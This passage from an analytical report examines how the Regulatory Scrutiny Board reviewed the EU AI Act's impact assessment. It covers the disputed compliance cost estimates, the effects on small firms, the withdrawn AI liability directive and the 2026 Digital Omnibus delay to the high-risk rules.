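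DG CNECT defined success as no violations of safety and fundamental rights, and rapid uptake of AI based on widespread trust. No law will prevent every violation, so evaluators also need to know how many would be acceptable. Providers would have to report safety incidents and breaches of fundamental rights that they learned of. But DG CNECT justified the law by arguing that opaque systems make breaches hard to detect, and reports will miss breaches that nobody notices. The other monitoring tools were investigations by national authorities, a public database of certain high-risk systems, and data on uptake. The Commission would review the law five years after it began to apply.

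### The second opinion

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board was satisfied with most of the revisions. It noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", and singled out the clearer explanations of how the law would interact with other initiatives and what the options contained. Two of its three reasons for rejecting the draft had been that these points were unclear.

The Board kept its remaining objection, about costs, but narrowed it. It found that DG CNECT had neither clearly justified its cost figures nor given their sources, which made it difficult to judge whether fixed costs would keep SMEs and new firms out of the market. It wanted DG CNECT to explain its method and the differences from the supporting study, an outside study done for the Commission. In response, DG CNECT expanded the annex on methods and added a passage on how far support for SMEs would offset their costs.

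The Board's comments after a positive opinion are normally advisory, but this time it wrote that the department "must take these recommendations into account" before the interservice consultation. It did not ask to see the report again, so nobody on the Board had to confirm that the new explanation of the costs was adequate.

### The liability law that never came

The Board was satisfied with the account of other initiatives, which seems generous in hindsight. In the final report, the European Commission wrote that the AI law would reduce the risk of harm in advance, while the later liability rules would deal with compensation. The AI law would also provide common definitions of an AI system and of high risk that the other initiatives could build on.

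This explains who does what, but it does not settle the balance the Board had asked about, because liability also deters harm. DG CNECT could have compared the preferred option with a package of lighter requirements and stricter liability, but it left liability out of all five options and deferred it to "distinct future rules".

A year later, the Board returned to the link between the AI Act and liability when it reviewed the Commission's impact assessment on AI liability. The Commission submitted the assessment on 4 March 2022, and the Board discussed it on 6 April and gave a positive opinion with reservations. The Board wanted the department to take better account of the AI Act, since safer systems should cause less damage and reduce the need for compensation. It could not tell whether the supporting studies and consultations had allowed for this effect. It also found the options incomplete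 again. The European Parliament had asked for a complete reversal of the burden of proof, which would require the defendant to show that it was not at fault, and the department had not explained why it left this option out.

The Commission proposed the AI liability directive in September 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. The preferred option in the impact assessment would have given them access to information that the AI Act requires firms to record. If a firm had broken relevant requirements of the Act, courts would have presumed a causal link, which the firm could try to disprove. The Commission estimated that easier proof would save victims about €2,000 per case.

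In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. It dropped proposals on patents and on the privacy of electronic communications at the same time. According to the technology news site eWeek, industry analysts saw the decision as a response to growing concern about regulatory burdens.

Victims still get some new help despite the withdrawal, because the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive. The directive now expressly covers software, including AI, and makes it easier to prove a claim in complex cases. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. They do not cover someone whom a biased system wrongly rejects for a job, although such discrimination was among the main reasons for the AI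 Act. That person must still rely on other laws, including national liability rules and anti-discrimination law.

Neither DG CNECT nor the Board could have known in 2021 that the liability proposal would fail. But the Board was right to press the point. The final report needed to show how well the AI Act's requirements would work if the liability rules were delayed, weakened or never adopted. The Board accepted a clear description of the plan without asking for that analysis.

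## Were the Board's doubts about costs and small firms borne out?

The Board was right to doubt the cost figures. DG CNECT took them from the supporting study but left out or reduced much of what the study had counted. It is harder to say whether the costs will keep small firms out of the market, because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

### The cost of one high-risk system

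The Regulatory Scrutiny Board attached DG CNECT's cost table to its second opinion. According to the table, a business would pay €6,000–7,000 to make one AI system meet the requirements and €3,000–7,500 to have it verified. The one-time cost for a high-risk system would therefore be €9,000–14,500. The business would also face recurring costs of €5,000–8,000.

Audits of the quality management system cost a further €1,000–2,000 a day, with renewals charged at €300 an hour. DG CNECT's table does not give the number of days an audit takes, which greatly affects the total cost. The supporting study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), estimates the first audit at €32,550–65,100 for a firm with 100 employees, or 21 to 42 days at the study's daily rate of €1,550. Even 21 days at the rates in DG CNECT's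 table would cost €21,000–42,000, more than all the other one-off costs.

A single firm would not always pay all the costs in this example. The European Commission explains in the final report that the firm using the system pays the €5,000–8,000, which is the yearly cost of human oversight, about a tenth of a full-time job. Only some high-risk systems, mainly safety components of products and remote biometric identification, need an outside check. A provider of recruitment software would check its own system and, on these figures, pay only €6,000–7,000.

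### How DG CNECT reached its figures

| | Board's annex | Final report | Supporting study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting the requirements, per system | €6,000–7,000 once | €6,000–7,000 | €29,277 a year, falling to €18,629 by 2025 |
| Human oversight, per system | €5,000–8,000, recurring | €5,000–8,000 a year, paid by the user | €7,764, included above |
| Outside check of one system | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 | €16,800–23,000 |
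| Quality management system | Audits only, priced by the day or hour | Audits only, priced by the day | €193,000–330,050 for a new system and one product, then €71,400 a year |
| Total for EU businesses in 2025 | Not given | €200–600 million | Up to about €1.5 billion |

Renda and colleagues assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated how much staff time each requirement would take, priced it at €32 an hour, and added the cost of some purchases and extra staff. This gave €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for record-keeping, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight, and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, which add up to 17% of the development cost. They then subtracted 36% from these compliance costs for 2025, because they expected firms to do some of this work anyway and to learn over time.

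DG CNECT assigned the cost of human oversight to users and left out the costs of robustness and accuracy, reasoning that any firm has to make sure its product works. This left about €10,800, which it reduced by a third to reach €6,000–7,000. Each step is reasonable, but together they probably count some savings twice. Robustness and accuracy make up 37% of the study's total, so leaving them out already removes as much as the study's whole discount.

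The discount is weak evidence. Renda and colleagues based it on how much data each sector uses, assumed firms could save at most half the costs, and expected most sectors to become much better prepared by 2025. For 2022, when they thought the law would take effect, their discount was only about 10%.

The hourly wage matters even more, because the rest of DG CNECT's figure is almost entirely staff time. Doubling the wage would double the cost to €12,000–14,000. At a workshop the study team held in October 2020, most of the experts said €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and Voss repeated the objection in 2022.

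The €3,000–7,500 for verification covers only one item from the study, the fee for an outside body to review the documentation. It leaves out the cost of preparing those documents, which the study put at €10,000–30,000 per firm. DG CNECT put its figure "into perspective" by citing French IT security certificates at €25,000–35,000 and the assessment of a laptop at about €25,000. Renda and colleagues had used the same examples to check their own, much higher estimate of €16,800–23,000.

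The final report names the supporting study as its source and explains how it handled oversight and robustness, which answers part of the Board's criticism. But Haataja and Bryson, who compared the two documents in 2021, warned that readers should treat the two as separate sources because the Commission had excluded some categories of cost.

The Board had also asked about costs to public authorities. Its annex gives 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state and five at EU level. The final report raises the EU figure to ten, to support a coordination body.

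### What the costs mean for a small firm

The final report's SME test, the part of an impact assessment that looks at smaller firms, compares firms by value added, roughly their sales minus what they buy from other businesses. A one-off cost of €14,500 would equal 21% of a year's value added for the average firm with fewer than ten employees (€69,000), 8% for the average SME (€174,000) and 0.02% for the average large firm (€71.6 million).

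Lower fees would not help much. A 20% reduction on a €7,500 check saves €1,500, which would bring the smallest firm's share down from 21% to 19%. The fees may also be higher than DG CNECT expected. BSI, a certification company, was still seeking permission to do these checks under the AI Act when it published its price list, *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). It charges €4,356 a day to review documentation, for at least three days, so a review costs at least €13,068. A 20% discount for the smallest firms lowers this to about €10,450, still well above the top of the 2021 range. Inflation explains some of the difference, and competitors may charge less.

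Free advice in regulatory sandboxes and access to EU-funded test facilities could save small firms significant sums, but mostly on costs that the €6,000–7,000 estimate excluded. The supporting study had left out external legal advice, and DG CNECT had left out most testing by dropping robustness and accuracy.

The SME test first concludes that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", but later says that support would not completely offset the costs, which might discourage some SMEs from entering certain markets. The second passage seems to be the one DG CNECT added in response to the Board, largely conceding its point.

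Ireland's Department of Enterprise later repeated another of the test's conclusions, that most SMEs would not be affected because they do not make high-risk AI. That may well be true, but the Board was asking about the firms that make high-risk AI or would like to make it.

### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, published a far higher estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The full report, ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), left out effects it called unquantifiable, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad.

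CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply by the supporting study's researchers, suggests that Mueller applied their 17% to all AI investment. The arithmetic fits, since the study's higher forecasts for EU investment from 2021 to 2025 total €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. That calculation would treat every AI system as high-risk and ignore what firms already do to meet the requirements.

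The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would count as high-risk. The study assumed 10% of systems, while DG CNECT assumed 5–15%. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% figure was arbitrary and that sectors accounting for up to 35% of the European economy were exposed. The Commission answered that the law covers only particular uses within those sectors.

Mueller was right that the 10% share was an assumption. But even with a share of 35%, DG CNECT's method would give compliance costs of only about €1 billion a year, a tenth of Mueller's figure. Most of the remaining gap comes from the cost per system, which is 17% of development costs in Mueller's calculation and about 4% in DG CNECT's.

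This part of the argument had little to do with the Board's question, because a small firm with one high-risk product pays the same whether 5% or 35% of other AI systems are high-risk. The firm's costs depend much more on whether it needs a new quality management system.

### Do firms already have a quality management system?

Mueller estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million. CEPS thought this was its own €330,000 for a new quality management system plus €71,400 for a year's maintenance. (Voss later turned the maximum into a minimum, writing that such a system costs "at least €400,000".)

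The Commission told Tech Monitor that this would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already had a quality management system and would have no additional costs. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Commission staff said including the cost would be "misleading".

The Commission had good reason to be cautious about the number. It came largely from one expert on medical software at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees. Only six of the 11 participants who answered a workshop survey found his estimates the most realistic. But the claim that other firms would pay nothing extra contradicts the supporting study, which estimated a cost of €117,750–174,800 for a firm that had to upgrade an existing system and bring one product to market. That includes €62,550 for an information security system, which the study predicted would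 become good practice. Without it, the cost would still be €55,200–112,250.

DG CNECT's reasoning also left out some firms. The final report assumes that companies whose products need an outside check, and suppliers of remote biometric identification, already have a quality management system. But the proposal required every provider of high-risk AI to have one, including makers of recruitment software. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an industry association, was particularly worried about small software companies "not used to product legislation".

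Parliament and the Council evidently agreed that the cost was real. Recital 146 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 146*, calls setting up a quality management system "one of the most costly obligations" and lets the smallest firms do it in a simplified way.

The supporting study's figures also show why the Board worried about fixed costs. A firm with 100 employees and no quality management system would pay €264,400–401,450 in the first year, and a firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000–319,000. A firm with half the staff would therefore pay only about a fifth less. The formula becomes implausible for tiny firms because it includes the cost of a full-time compliance employee for each one, but they would still have to do much of the work.

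The Commission had the stronger argument about the total cost, while Mueller was more convincing on quality management systems. But the total was more memorable, and The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still used it in a headline after the law had passed. The same article cites a DIGITALEUROPE estimate of €3.3 billion a year. That matches the supporting study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, whereas its upper estimate for the EU was €726 million.

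### What companies said in 2025

The 2021 figures cannot be checked directly against later evidence, because Parliament and the Council changed the proposed law. They added rules for general-purpose AI models and required some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. They also exempted some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. DG CNECT's estimates cover none of these changes, some of which raise costs while others lower them.

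The best account of companies' experience is *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The researchers conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. The German AI Association supported the study, and the researchers chose participants for variety, so the interviews show what kinds of problems firms face but not how common or expensive those problems are.

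Several answers support the Board's doubts. Participants described a disproportionate burden on SMEs, and some spoke of avoiding high-risk products altogether. A small legal technology firm said its development work now had to go through an extra round of legal and compliance review.

The recruitment technology company Empion called the AI Act's requirements "by no means unfeasible", since documentation was already part of good engineering. This supports DG CNECT's view that firms would do some of the work anyway. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules at about 90%. Such a firm has little new to learn, but it may have to document the same work twice.

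In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that the EU's digital laws are each well targeted but together create significant complexity. The Board had partly foreseen this problem when it asked how the AI law would fit with other legislation.

Other costs arose because the authorities and standards bodies were late. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, did not know how auditors would check its products, because there was no designated body to ask. The company was unsure which work to do straight away and which to postpone. The Board had not raised this risk, but Renda and colleagues had warned that qualified inspection bodies were "in extremely short supply" and that assessments might cost much more in the first years.

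Technical standards were late too. *Making digital regulation work*, an article published by OECD.AI, counted about 35 planned standards and estimated that a firm needs six to 12 months to apply one. Most were due at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, only months before the high-risk rules were to start in August 2026.

Late standards add to the high fixed costs, though they are a separate problem. The 2021 SME test assumed standards would save small firms from working out their own methods. Without them, each firm has to interpret the law itself or pay someone to do so, which large firms can afford more easily.

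### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025, before most of the AI Act applied, the Commission proposed changing it. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives late standards, missing guidance and delays in designating authorities as the main reasons, and warns that these problems could significantly increase compliance costs. It also states that the compliance burden falls disproportionately on SMEs and slightly larger firms, which is much closer to the Board's position than the SME test's first conclusion was.

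The Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards or other support were available. It also wanted to extend some of the relief for SMEs, such as simpler technical documentation, to companies just above the SME size limit, and to widen access to sandboxes. The Commission's AI Office would supervise many systems built on general-purpose models and run an EU-level sandbox. These new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, compared with ten in the 2021 report for a much smaller role.

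The European Parliament and the Council signed the final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, days before the high-risk rules were due to start, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the rules are delayed by 16 months, to December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies and authorities time to catch up, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a quality management system for firms that must have one.

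The Board had no impact assessment of the 2025 amendments to judge, because the Commission argued that they were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That argument is hard to accept for the delay, since a fixed date, a date tied to the standards and a longer grace period for small firms were obvious alternatives. The cover of the 2025 proposal refers only to a staff working document, while the cover of the 2021 proposal's impact assessment refers to the Board's opinions.

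The Commission explains its reasoning in that document and estimates that the changes could save €297–433 million. It says the analysis builds in many cases on the original impact assessment of the AI Act, whose cost figures the Board had found poorly justified.
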